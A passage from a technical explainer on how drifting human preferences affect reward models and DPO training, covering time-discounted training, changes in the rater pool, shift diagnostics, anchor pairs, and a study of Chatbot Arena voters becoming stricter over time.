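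They prove a guarantee for a simple class of policies, in which a response's log-probability is, up to normalisation, a weighted sum of d features. The weights that describe the best policy may move over time, suddenly or gradually, as long as the total distance they travel stays within a known limit B, the variation budget. The shortfall in expected reward, compared with the best policy at time T, is then at most of the order of

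d × B^½ × n^(−¼)

where n is the number of comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors. Without drift, standard methods achieve n^(−½). Halving that bound takes four times as much data, while halving the bound under drift takes sixteen times as much.

The guarantee is weaker when drift never stops. If preferences keep moving at a constant rate and the developer collects equal batches, B grows in proportion to n. The bound then grows like n^¼, so it doesn't show that more data will help. The guarantee also doesn't cover the full language models in the experiments, whose internal features change during training.

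The proof sets the discount at γ = 1 − √(B / (dT)), so a developer needs to know B to use it. In Son and colleagues' synthetic test, the true weights are known. They have d = 8 dimensions and move along a quarter circle of radius 2, so B is about 3.14. With T = 101, the formula gives γ = 0.94. A developer can't calculate B this way from real preference data, because the true weights are unknown.

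### Tests with simulated drift

Son and colleagues simulated all the drift in their experiments. In the synthetic test, discounts from 0.5 to 0.97 gave similar final accuracy, and ordinary DPO did worse. A sliding window, which keeps recent batches at full weight and drops the rest, did about as well as discounting but depended more on choosing the right length.

Other tests of NS-DPO used Llama-2-7b-chat. One used survey questions on world affairs, with answers that shifted gradually from American opinions to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones over 100 time steps. On held-out questions, NS-DPO predicted the new preferences more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding the time step to the prompt, so that the model could in principle learn the trend, made little difference.

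One test of NS-DPO simulated a sudden change by labelling 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs with one reward model before a change point and another after it. The change point was step 51, 66 or 81 of 100, and the share of pairs on which the two reward models disagreed ranged from 50% to 100%. NS-DPO's advantage grew as the change came later and affected more pairs. The advantage reached as much as 20 points in this test and a similar one that switched from a helpfulness score to a safety score. When the change affected 70% of pairs or fewer, NS-DPO only matched ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback.

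The weight given to the newer comparisons explains much of this. If preferences change at step 81, only 20% of the comparisons reflect the new preferences, so ordinary DPO mostly learns the old ones. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, that 20% carries about 65% of the total weight.

The test with the safety score made the task even easier when the change was sudden, because Son and colleagues used the known change point to set the discount. Their formula gives verdicts from just before the change about 1% of the weight of the newest ones. A developer who knew the change point could drop the earlier verdicts instead.

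These experiments show that discounting works when the newest preferences are what matter and they differ sharply from the old ones. They don't show how quickly real raters' preferences change, or whether a single discount suits those changes.

### How much to discount

With a discount of γ per batch and a long history of equal batches, the mean age of the weighted data is γ / (1 − γ) batches. A discount of 0.95 gives a mean age of 19 batches, which is 19 days if the batches are daily and 19 months if they are monthly. The same discount can therefore be far too strong for one developer and far too weak for another.

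The effective sample size is (1 + γ) / (1 − γ) batches, which is 39 when the discount γ is 0.95. A sliding window of the latest 39 batches has the same mean age and effective sample size.

Discounting older comparisons more heavily tracks changes faster but leaves less data. Suppose a developer has 100 weekly batches of 50 comparisons. The detailed response's win share stayed at 65% until January and then fell steadily to 45% over the last 26 weeks, with no change in inputs. The table shows the win share the developer would expect in July under each discount.

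| Discount per week | Mean age in weeks | Effective sample size | Estimated win share | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 50 | 5,000 | 62% | 0.7 points |
| 0.95 | 18 | 1,900 | 56% | 1.1 points |
| 0.8 | 4 | 450 | 48% | 2.4 points |
| 0.5 | 1 | 150 | 46% | 4.1 points |

The mean age for 0.95 is slightly below 19 because the record stops at 100 weeks. With a discount of 0.95, the estimate is still 11 points too high, and its small standard error does not reflect this error. A discount of 0.8 comes much closer here, but it would discard far more data than necessary if the share had taken five years to fall by the same amount. To choose between discounts, the developer can hold out the newest verdicts from training and test each discount on them.

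If a developer changed the rating instructions or the AI judge on a known date, grouping comparisons by version is better than discounting them by age. For example, if it introduces a new instruction in May and withdraws it in June, April's verdicts are more relevant in July than May's are, but any discount by age gives more weight to May's.

### The cost when only the inputs have changed

Under pure covariate shift, a verdict from two years ago is as valid as one from last week, so discounting older verdicts reduces precision without improving validity. In the table, a discount of 0.95 cuts the effective sample size from 5,000 to 1,900, so the developer would need about 2.6 times as many comparisons to restore the original precision.

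NS-DPO matched ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback data without drift, so Son and colleagues argue that it is safe to use when the developer doesn't know whether preferences have drifted. But they assigned the time steps in that test at random, so old and new batches contained the same kinds of input. Discounting reduced the effective sample size from 10,000 to about 3,900, but no type of prompt lost more weight than any other. With only 500 test comparisons, a small loss of accuracy would also have been hard to detect.

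Suppose a developer reduces the weight of each comparison by 5% a week. It collects 50 general comparisons a week, and a year ago it also ran a special round of 2,000 medical comparisons. It has collected almost no medical comparisons since, though users still ask medical questions. Each of those 2,000 comparisons now has a weight of 0.95⁵², or 0.07, so together they make up 29% of the data but only 12% of the total weight. In a model whose parameters serve all topics, the medical comparisons therefore have less influence on training, although none of them are out of date.

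If the model is too simple to tell types of prompt apart, discounting older labels can partly correct for a change in the mix. In the earlier example, how-to prompts fell from 70% to 30% between two equal rounds of labels, one in January and one 26 weeks later in July. Equal weights give the detailed response a win share of 55%, while a discount of 0.95 per week gives 49%, which is closer to July's true 45%. But if students return in September and restore January's mix, the true share is 65% again and the discounted estimate is further off than the equally weighted one. Importance weights would adjust to the restored mix, because they depend on which prompts users send rather than on when raters judged them.

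## Changes in who the raters are

Suppose the prompts, the responses and every rater's preferences are the same in July as in January, but the developer has hired different people. Raters in group A prefer the more detailed response 80% of the time, and raters in group B prefer it 30% of the time. Group A gives 70% of the verdicts in January and 30% in July. The pool's preference probability is an average over the groups:

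P(detailed wins | input) = Σ P(group | input) × P(detailed wins | input, group)

January: 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65%

July: 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 30% = 45%

The majority now prefers the less detailed response, although nobody has changed their mind. The majority preference switches when group A's share drops below 40%, so replacing a few raters in a pool near that point can reverse which response the reward model scores higher. But the two scores are nearly equal there, so the policy would hardly change.

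### The same change as covariate shift and as concept shift

The calculation is the same as in the covariate shift example with how-to and factual prompts. But a developer can tell those prompts apart by reading them, and can't tell who judged a comparison by reading its text.

If the developer stores each rater's group and treats it as part of the input, the preference probability for each combination of prompt, responses and group is the same in both months, and only the mix of combinations changes. This is covariate shift, so importance weighting works. With the same weights as in the prompt example, 0.43 for group A and 2.33 for group B, January's verdicts give the detailed response a win share of 45%, the same as in July.

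If the developer doesn't store each rater's group, the input is only the prompt and the responses. Their distribution is the same in both months, but the preference probability has fallen from 65% to 45%. The same change in raters is now concept shift, and weights based on the prompts and responses can't correct it.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such a variable "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the verdict but is not an input to the reward model. In its example, a company asks users of its college-admissions chatbot whether they want information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the US. Most users have high incomes and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. If more low-income students used the chatbot, the overall verdicts would change even if no student changed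 their mind.

In *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, Tasche (2022) proves when it is safe to leave a variable out. Provided the old data cover the new inputs, covariate shift still holds after every possible change in the mix only if the variable does not improve predictions of the label in the old data. A developer with group labels for January can check this by fitting one model with the group and one without. If the group improves the predictions, leaving it out can turn a later change in the rater pool into concept shift.

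If raters write their own prompts, as in the earlier example of medical experts, a new pool also changes the inputs. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) points out that several kinds of shift can then occur at once. Suppose 80% of experts' prompts and 20% of other users' prompts are technical. On technical prompts, experts prefer the answer with more jargon 90% of the time, and other users prefer it 40% of the time. If experts fall from half of the users to a fifth, technical prompts fall from 50% to 32% of the total. The answer with more jargon also wins less often on technical prompts, 65% of the time instead of 80%. Weighting by type of prompt corrects only for the change in the share of technical prompts.

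### How much real rater pools differ

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared crowdworkers with screened experts on MultiPref, a dataset in which two raters from each group judged each of 10,461 comparisons. In 2,885 comparisons, the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts. The two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of those 2,885.

That figure doesn't show that the pools have different preferences, because two raters can agree by chance. If all four raters had the same 80% chance of preferring one response, the pools would choose opposite winners in about 11% of such cases. Jha's test of three AI judges provides better evidence. All three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 points, and two samples from the same pool would rarely produce such a consistent difference. Some of the difference may come from the experts disagreeing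 with each other, which they did in half of all comparisons, rather than from different preferences.

Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the win rates of the six language models in the data by at most 2.8 points and left their ranking the same. These changes are far smaller than the 20-point fall in the running example. But a model's win rate can stay about the same even when the results of individual comparisons change, since the model may gain on some and lose on others. A reward model learns from the individual comparisons, so a stable ranking does not show that a change of raters is harmless.

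### Weighting by rater group

Survey researchers have long weighted respondents to match a population. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, apply the same method to annotators:

weight = group's share of the target population / group's share of the rater pool

If a pool is two thirds group A and one third group B, and the population is half and half, the weights are 0.75 for group A and 1.5 for group B. Each annotation from group B therefore counts twice as much as one from group A. The PAIR method achieves this by duplicating annotations from the under-represented group.

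The verdicts can be weighted to match a target population other than July's rater pool, such as the product's users. If July's mix only reflects which staffing company had people available, it is no better a target than January's. Suppose half of the users have group A's tastes and half have group B's. Weighting either month's verdicts to match that split gives the detailed response a win share of 55%, so the difference between the months disappears.

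Like weights based on the verdict, group weights affect even a fully flexible reward model. The reward model isn't given the rater's group, so it learns one average preference probability for each input, and the weights determine how much each group contributes to that average.

Eckman and colleagues tested PAIR in a simulation where annotators labeled 3,000 tweets as offensive or not, rather than giving pairwise preferences. Half of the simulated population was more likely than the other half to call a tweet offensive. A classifier trained on too few annotations from the more sensitive half gave badly calibrated probabilities, and the error grew with the difference between the halves. With PAIR's duplicated annotations, the classifier was about as well calibrated as one trained on a representative pool. Accuracy was similar with every pool, so it would not have revealed the problem. On hate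 speech, which was rarer, PAIR clearly helped only with tweets that divided the annotators.

The simulation guarantees two conditions that a developer can't take for granted. One is that the recorded groups capture the differences between raters that affect their verdicts. Suppose the developer records only age, and 80% of group A but only 20% of group B are under 40. The share of raters under 40 then falls from 62% in January to 38% in July. Weighting January's verdicts to match July's age mix gives the detailed response a win share of 59%, which removes only about a third of the 20-point error.

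The other condition is that preferences within each group stay the same. If group A's preference for detail also fell from 80% to 60%, the detailed response would win 39% of July's comparisons, but the group weights would still give an estimate of 45%.

If the groups judge different kinds of prompts, the developer also has to weight combinations of group and prompt type. If the developer can't predict the future mix of raters, it can train for the least favourable mix.

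### What a reward model learns from a mixed pool

Even if every rater follows a Bradley–Terry model, the pool generally doesn't. In a Bradley–Terry model, score gaps add up, so the gap between a long and a short response equals the gap between long and medium plus the gap between medium and short. This fails for the pool if, for example, half the raters score each response 3 points above the next shorter one and the other half have no preference.

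| Pair | First half of raters | Second half | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium over short | 95% | 50% | 73% |
| Long over medium | 95% | 50% | 73% |
| Long over short | 99.8% | 50% | 75% |

A preference of 73% corresponds to a gap of about 0.98 points. Two such gaps add up to 1.95 points, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the long response beats the short one 88% of the time. The true figure is 75%, because raters who already choose the longer response 95% of the time can't choose it much more often, and the indifferent raters still split evenly.

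Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) that such mixtures exist. No single set of scores fits every pair, so the best fit depends on how often each pair occurs in the data. The same problem arises with the cyclic preferences that Munos and colleagues describe, but here the pool's preferences contain no cycle.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when context is hidden, a reward model trained on unlimited data, with pairs drawn uniformly at random, ranks responses by their Borda count. This is the average probability that a response beats the others, and it is named after a voting rule that gives candidates points for each rival a voter ranks below them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda winner can differ from the option that beats every other one head-to-head.

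Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of rater and three responses, A, B and C. The rewards in the example imply that raters prefer B to A 50.2% of the time and B to C 52.0% of the time, so B wins both comparisons. But they prefer A to C 57.5% of the time. If A and B are equally common in the data, B gets the highest score when C makes up 2% of the responses, but A does when C makes up 4%.

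A mixed pool can also produce a compromise that few raters want. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) compares this to serving lukewarm coffee to two people who both dislike it. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of raters strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. The Borda count ranks medium summaries first, although their average reward across the three groups of raters is the lowest.

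### Why it is hard to recover unrecorded groups

If each rater gives only one verdict, the developer can't infer the groups afterwards, because a pool in which everyone prefers the detailed response 65% of the time produces the same data as January's mixture of groups A and B. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) concludes that unlabelled users can't be clustered when each may have made only one comparison.

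Several verdicts from one person provide more information. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result that identifying hidden types of rater requires rankings of three or more responses, which each contain several linked comparisons. Shirali and colleagues show that a developer can estimate how much raters differ even from two verdicts known to come from the same person. Suppose each rater judges two similar pairs. If everyone prefers detail 65% of the time, 42% of raters choose the detailed response both times. In January's mixed pool, 47.5% do. The developer can therefore detect this difference with only an anonymous number for each rater.

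However, public datasets often lack the information needed to compare rater pools. Jha couldn't repeat the comparison on HelpSteer2, which omits annotator identities, or on PRISM, where no two people rate the same item.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single one. They tested it on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, separately and combined. In one version of the model, the text accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined. The lower figure indicates that a variable is missing, and the model produced it without access to the rating criterion. The model can't identify the missing variable, and this version assumes that the scores follow a bell curve.

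### Changes within one rater

A rater may also judge differently when tired, distressed or distracted. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe this with the same kind of average, replacing rater groups with the states a rater can be in:

P(detailed wins | input) = Σ P(state) × P(detailed wins | input, state)

Raters' states act like noise if they vary independently between raters and over time, and their effects centre on a stable preference probability. A larger dataset then reduces their influence. The effects have to balance in the probabilities, not just in the scores. Suppose a rater's usual score gap is 1.39 points, which gives a preference probability of 80%, and the rater's state adds or subtracts one point equally often. The average preference probability is then 76%.

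The effects persist if some state becomes more common for a long period and pushes verdicts in one direction. If a fraction f of verdicts come from raters in that state, and it changes their preference probability by δ, the pool's preference probability changes by f × δ. The largest values in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustration are f = 20% and δ = 15 points, which give a change of 3 points. A state that affected half of all verdicts would have to lower those raters' preference for detail by 40 points to explain the running example's 20-point fall.

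Correlation between raters doesn't alter this average change, but it makes the change harder to measure. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. If each rater gives one verdict, the standard error of a win share near 50% is about 7 points instead of 1.6, so the 3-point change would be hard to detect.

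The paper proposes a hypothesis and an audit plan but does not measure the effect. Its values for f, δ and the correlation are illustrative, and most of its evidence on working conditions comes from content moderation and safety labelling rather than preference ranking. The audit would test whether verdicts drift during a session or after a run of distressing prompts. Stable verdicts after controlling for topic, model version and instructions would count against the hypothesis. Following the same people over time, as one can with repeat voters on Chatbot Arena, helps separate changes in individual raters from changes in the pool.

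### Whether every concept shift is really covariate shift

One could object that concept shift is only covariate shift with a variable missing from the input. Adding the rater's group to the input turns July's concept shift into covariate shift, and adding how tired the rater is would do the same for a shift caused by tiredness. With enough variables, the preference probability for each input would never change.

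This is true by definition, but the new name helps only if the developer has recorded the variable and its values overlap between rounds. The developer needs the record to calculate the weights, and if the values don't overlap, there are no January verdicts to reweight.

| Variable added to the input | Does the developer have it? | Do January and July share its values? |
|---|---|---|
| Rater group | If raters or their employer supplied it | Usually, except for newly recruited groups |
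| Individual rater | Sometimes | Only for raters who took part in both rounds |
| Time since the session began | If it has timestamps and rater identifiers | Usually |
| Tiredness or distress | Rarely | Probably |
| Version of the instructions | Usually | Not if a new version replaced the old one |
| Calendar date | Usually | No |

Calendar time fails the second test completely, because dates never recur. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that even the size of a concept shift is undefined where the inputs of two datasets don't overlap, because the data don't limit what the labels would have been. To use January's verdicts, the developer has to replace the date with something that recurs and might explain the change, such as the rater's group or the time of day.

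When January's data cover only some of the groups in July's pool, they can give only a range for July's win share. Suppose July's pool is 30% group A, 50% group B and 20% raters from a country where the developer had never recruited. If groups A and B still prefer the detailed response at January's rates of 80% and 30%, they contribute 0.3 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 39 points to its win share. The new raters could contribute anything from 0 to 20 points, so July's figure is between 39% and 59%, and only verdicts from the new raters can narrow that range.

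Adding variables also reduces the overlap. Ten yes-or-no facts about each rater define 1,024 groups, so a round of 10,000 comparisons averages about ten verdicts per group and probably has none for many groups. A developer who adds variables until preferences look stable may have too few verdicts in each group to estimate those preferences.

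## Telling the kinds of shift apart

A developer with verdicts from both January and July can measure how much the inputs changed and how much the verdicts on similar inputs changed. It can also keep the inputs fixed by showing raters the same comparisons in both months. A study of more than a million votes on Chatbot Arena keeps the inputs only partly fixed, because the language models stay the same but users write new prompts.

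### Splitting the difference between two rounds

A common measure of the difference between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ P_July(z) × log[P_July(z) / P_January(z)]

The sum runs over every possible outcome z. The divergence is 0 if both months have the same distribution, and it grows as July's typical outcomes become rarer in January. If z is a whole comparison, input and verdict together, the divergence splits exactly into two parts:

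total = change in inputs + change in verdicts given the input

This works because the probability of a comparison is P(input) × P(verdict | input), and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The second part compares the two months' preference probabilities for each input and averages the result over July's inputs. The same probability also equals P(verdict) × P(input | verdict), so one can split by verdict first:

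total = change in verdict shares + change in inputs given the verdict

*A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues, 2022) bases its tests on these two splits. The table applies both splits to three versions of the fall from 65% to 45%, with the type of prompt as the input.

| Cause of the fall | Total | Inputs | Verdicts given input | Verdict shares | Inputs given verdict |
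|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New mix of prompts (covariate shift) | 0.339 | 0.339 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.256 |
| Selection by verdict (prior shift) | 0.083 | 0.019 | 0.064 | 0.083 | 0 |
| Less taste for detail (concept shift) | 0.108 | 0 | 0.108 | 0.083 | 0.025 |

The verdict shares change by 0.083 in every row, so we have to use the zeros to tell the three cases apart. Each kind of shift leaves a different part unchanged. Figures above zero are easier to misread. In the first row, splitting by verdict first shows changes in both the verdict shares and the inputs given the verdict, although only the prompts users sent had changed.

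The total divergence is highest for the new mix of prompts, where January's preference probabilities are still correct in July, so a larger divergence does not mean more harm.

### Estimating the parts from text

Real prompts and responses rarely repeat, so the developer can't rely on counts. Maia Polo and colleagues train a classifier to predict which round a comparison came from. As with importance weights, the classifier's odds give the ratio of the comparison's probabilities in the two rounds. The average logarithm of this ratio over held-out July comparisons estimates the divergence. A classifier trained on the input and the verdict estimates the total divergence, and one trained on only the input estimates the input part. Subtracting the second estimate from the first gives the part due to changes in verdicts given the input.

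To check whether an estimate could be due to chance, they shuffle the round labels many times and recalculate the estimate each time. When testing for a change in the distribution of inputs given the verdict, they shuffle the labels only among comparisons with the same verdict. They can't do the same for verdicts given the input, because nearly every input occurs only once. Instead, they fit a model of the preference probability, use it to draw artificial verdicts for the same inputs, and check whether the real verdicts differ more between rounds than the artificial ones do.

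The last test depends on the accuracy of that model. Maia Polo and colleagues prove that the test's false alarm rate is at most the chosen level, say 5%, plus the distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones, measured over the whole set of test verdicts. Suppose raters are evenly split on every pair and the model puts the probability at 52%. With 1,000 test comparisons, the limit rises from 5% to about 52%. The actual rate may be much lower, but the theorem no longer guarantees a rate near 5%. Reward models are often wrong by more than two percentage points.

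One experiment by Maia Polo and colleagues shows how a diagnosis can guide the choice of correction. They took images of handwritten digits from one collection and gradually mixed in images from another. The tests found a change in the inputs but none in the labels given the inputs, which suggested importance weighting. A weighted classifier did predict the mixed data better than an unweighted one. In another experiment, on the credit records of a million Brazilians, the inputs drifted from the start. After February 2020 the total shift began to grow faster than the shift in the inputs, so the relation between people's finances and late payment was changing too. They suspect that banks' relief measures during the pandemic were the cause.

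Preference data are harder because a new policy often has a recognisable style. If a classifier can identify nearly every July comparison from the text alone, the two rounds hardly overlap, which violates an assumption of the method. The total and the input part are then both very large, and the error in their difference can hide a preference change of about 0.1.

A developer who works with categories of prompts instead of raw text has to assign the categories the same way in both rounds. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which analyses Chatbot Arena votes from April to July 2025, reports a sharp drop in prompts that test instruction following. Most of the drop came from replacing the AI model that sorts the prompts. Four larger models voted on which test prompts belonged in the category. For every 100 they placed in it, the old sorter flagged about 157 prompts and the new one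 about 79. That difference could halve the category's share even if users asked the same things.

### Anchor pairs

An anchor pair is a fixed prompt with two fixed responses that the developer shows raters in each round. Because the input is identical, a lasting change in the result must come from the raters or from the conditions they judge under, such as the instructions or the collection form. Comparing results across rounds requires no classifier or model of preferences.

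It does need many verdicts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂, with a 5% false alarm rate, the number of independent verdicts in each round has to be about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

For a move from 60% to 65%, this gives about 1,470 verdicts per round. A fall from 65% to 45% requires about 93, while a move from 60% to 62% requires about 9,300. The developer could get 1,500 verdicts by showing 50 anchor pairs to 30 raters each. In a round of 10,000 comparisons, 15% would then go to pairs that add little new training data.

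Asking the same people twice takes fewer raters than recruiting new ones for each round. If 12.5% of raters switch to the detailed response between rounds and 7.5% switch away from it, a net change of five points, about 620 raters are enough to detect the change. But some may remember their first answer, and a fixed panel can't show whether the developer has since hired raters with different tastes.

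Pairs on which raters are almost unanimous make poor anchors. If the score gap changes by 0.5, a 50% preference moves by 12 percentage points but a 95% preference by only 2 or 3. Averaging over all anchors can also hide changes that go in opposite directions. If raters want more detail in how-to answers and less in factual ones, the average may not move. Testing the two types separately would show both changes, but it doubles the cost.

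If the labels on the anchors stay the same while the detailed response's overall share falls, the developer should first suspect a change in the inputs. Raters might still have changed their minds about something the anchors don't cover. For example, anchors chosen in January contain no coding prompts if the product gained its coding tool in March. Some anchors also go out of date, like the response that names a former prime minister, and it is better to retire those than to count them as evidence of a change in taste.

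LMArena uses "anchoring" in a different sense, to mean fixing the score of one old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 and expressing all other scores relative to it. Since only differences between scores have meaning, this sets the zero point but doesn't correct for changes in preference. If voters came to like Mixtral's answers less, every other model's score would go up.

### Votes on models that did not change

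On Chatbot Arena, a user writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes that one is better, that they tie, or that both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. The site kept some models in circulation unchanged for months, which made them close to a set of anchors.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used these models in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* to test whether people had become harder to please. They took 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models from the site's public log, covering May 2023 to August 2024. Each model was either a dated version that the vendor promised not to change or an open model with a single published set of weights. They left out names such as "gemini-pro" because the vendor could swap the model behind the name.

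They describe a vote with a threshold model. A voter perceives the two answers as having quality q_A and q_B and has a standard r that an answer must reach:

both are bad, if max(q_A, q_B) < r

For a fixed pair of models, this verdict can become more common because voters raise r, because they look more closely and notice more flaws, or because the answers get worse, for instance on harder prompts. Chen and colleagues describe voters as becoming "pickier" in the first two cases. Both would be concept shift, since the same input would receive a different verdict. Harder prompts would be covariate shift.

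To measure the trend, they fitted

P(both are bad) = α(pair) + β × months + prompt controls

Each pair of models has its own baseline α, known as a fixed effect, so only changes within pairs affect β. Suppose voters reject both answers 30% of the time for two weak models and 10% of the time for two strong ones. If the site starts showing the strong pair more often, the overall rejection rate falls, but β stays at zero because neither pair's rejection rate has changed.

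| Outcome | Change per month, whole period | Change per month, 2024 only |
|---|---|---|
| Both are bad | +1.71 points | +1.91 points |
| One answer wins | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| Tie | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Stronger model wins, among votes with a winner | +0.13 | 0.00 |

"Both are bad" averaged 17.1% of votes, so a rise of 1.71 points a month is large. Chen and colleagues put the standard error of the rise at 0.18, after allowing for events that affect all voters in the same week. Without that allowance it would have been 0.07, which would overstate the amount of information in the votes more than sixfold. The 1,470 verdicts for an anchor test also have to be independent, so it is better to collect them over several weeks than in one afternoon.

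Most pairs were on the site only briefly. The median vote comes from a pair with a history of 2.1 months, so the long trend depends on linking many short histories. The few pairs with at least six months of votes show a slower rise of 1.10 points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The rejection rate rose for all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average.

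### Whether preferences between answers changed

In 2024, the stronger model's share of votes with a winner was flat. Chen and colleagues define the stronger model by a Bradley–Terry rating fitted to the whole period. Its share changed little from January to August (95% interval −1.9 to +1.9 points), while rejections rose by about 14 points. A reward model trained only on winners and losers would therefore have been much less exposed to this drift than one trained to predict which answers people find acceptable.

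The evidence for stable preferences comes only from 2024. In the first months of the data, in 2023, the stronger model's share fell to 9.4 points below its May level, and from December it stayed 4 to 6 points below. A drop from 70% to 65%, for example, would mean that the score gap had shrunk by about a quarter. Only 8% of the votes date from 2023, and the earliest involve a small set of models, so the fall may be weak evidence about voters in general.

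Even the flat share is an average over comparisons that the voters selected, because rejecting both responses removes a comparison from the votes with a winner. Stricter voters can change the share without changing which answers they prefer, as in the earlier example where raters rejected both responses on half of how-to prompts. A flat share could also conceal a real change that happens to offset the effect of this selection. Chen and colleagues suggest asking every voter both which answer is better and whether it is acceptable, which would remove the problem.

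A flat share for the stronger model also doesn't rule out the change in the January and July example. If detail has little to do with a model's strength, voters could turn against detailed answers while stronger models win as often as before. The log records the length of both answers, so the same method could test whether voters' taste for longer ones has changed. LMArena already provides some evidence for 2025. It estimates how much style features, including length and formatting, contribute to winning a vote, and describes these estimates as fairly stable over time.

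### Prompts, serving and the website

Users wrote new prompts throughout the period, so the inputs changed even though the pairs of models stayed the same. Chen and colleagues tried to rule out harder prompts, changes in how companies ran the models, and changes to the website as explanations.

| Votes or method used | Rise in "both are bad" per month |
|---|---|
| All votes, no controls | 1.71 points |
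| Controls for language, code, maths and difficulty | 1.63 |
| Also for length of prompt and conversation | 1.57 |
| Easy, single-turn English prompts only | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions only | 1.41 |
| Open-weight models only | 2.12 |
| Models with stable answer length only | 1.16 |
| Change within periods between major website updates | 2.61 |
| Change within periods between any website updates | 1.03 |

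The rise is positive in all 28 reported variants. Prompts are the weakest point, because the log contains no text. It has seven tags for difficulty and similar qualities. A single AI model assigned them to all prompts by the same written criteria, which avoids the artefact in LMArena's later figures, but a tag can't distinguish a hard proof from a very hard one.

Chen and colleagues estimate how much unrecorded prompt features would have to matter to explain the trend. The recorded features explain 2% of the variation in votes within pairs, and including them lowers the trend by 0.14 points. If unrecorded features changed over time in the same proportion, they would remove the whole trend once all prompt features together explained 23% of the variation. That figure isn't extraordinary, although Chen and colleagues stress that it is about twelve times what the recorded features explain. Prompt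 features would explain 23% if voters rejected both answers 53% of the time on the hardest fifth of prompts and 8% of the time on the rest. The rise persists on easy prompts and in each of the seven most common languages, which is stronger evidence against harder prompts as the cause.

Even a model with fixed weights can give different answers if its host changes the system prompt or the length limit. Chen and colleagues looked for signs of this in answer length. Only eight of the 40 models they checked were stable by their strict rule. Llama 3 70B's answers, for example, got 5.9% longer each month, after allowing for the opponent, the length of the prompt and whether it was in English. The rise among stable models is about two thirds of the main estimate, though these models also cover a different period and set of opponents.

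The public history of the website's code records 56 changes to the voting page. At the eleven largest, the share of rejections moved by an average of 1.6 percentage points in either direction, and it moved by just as much at arbitrary dates chosen for comparison. The share fell at seven of the eleven, and the only two statistically significant movements were falls, so these changes probably didn't cause the rise in rejections.

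### The same voters and new voters

Votes on a site can become harsher because voters change their standards or because stricter voters replace them. Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 voters who were active for at least a month and found that their rejection rate on the same pairs of models rose by 1.90 points a month. When they compared only votes by the same voter on the same pair, more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points, with a standard error of 0.68.

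Voters who joined later were also stricter. Their chance of rejecting both answers from a given pair was 1.25 percentage points higher for each month later they cast their first vote. They may have already used better AI systems elsewhere, or they may have been different kinds of people.

The log identifies voters by network address, which weakens the evidence on individual voters. Students on one campus may share an address, and a person who moves house gets a new one. If different people used an address in January and in June, part of the change within a "voter" is a change in the pool of voters. This hardly matters for training a reward model, because its input doesn't include who voted, so both kinds of change are concept shift. The distinction matters to a developer who is deciding whether to retrain its existing raters or recruit others.

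Chen and colleagues explain the trend with adaptation-level theory, in which people judge things against a reference formed by past experience. As AI improves, the reference rises and the same answer seems worse. They found that voters were no harsher just after seeing a strong model, which suggests that any adaptation is slow. But the average strength of the models on the site rose almost linearly with time (a correlation of 0.99), so the data can't separate the effect of better models from that of anything else that grew over the same months.

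### Correcting for the drift

If voters become equally stricter towards all models, the developer can measure the drift on some models and subtract it from the results of others. Suppose voters reject both answers in 15% of a model's pairs in January and 22% in May, while the rejection rate for pairs without that model rises by 6 points. After adjustment, the rejection rate for the model's pairs rises by 1 point instead of 7.

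Chen and colleagues tested this on 18 models with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. Without adjustment, 17 of them showed a significant rise in rejections, on average 1.40 points a month, so anyone tracking each model separately would have concluded that nearly all had got worse. For each model, they then estimated the monthly drift from pairs that did not include it and subtracted that drift. This reduced the average rise to 0.19 points. Three models still showed a significant rise, and one showed a significant fall.

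The test shows that the models share most of the drift, but it doesn't identify the cause, because the subtraction removes anything that affects all models equally, including harder prompts or a change to the website. This helps a developer see whether its own model got worse, but a developer who wants to know whether raters changed has reason to use fixed prompts and responses as anchors, which Chen and colleagues also recommend as the stricter method.

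Subtracting the drift isn't always right either. If users really need better answers in July than they did in January, a developer who adjusts July's verdicts to January's standard will overstate how satisfied users are. Chen and colleagues advise reporting both the raw and adjusted figures.

### Two changes that nearly cancelled out

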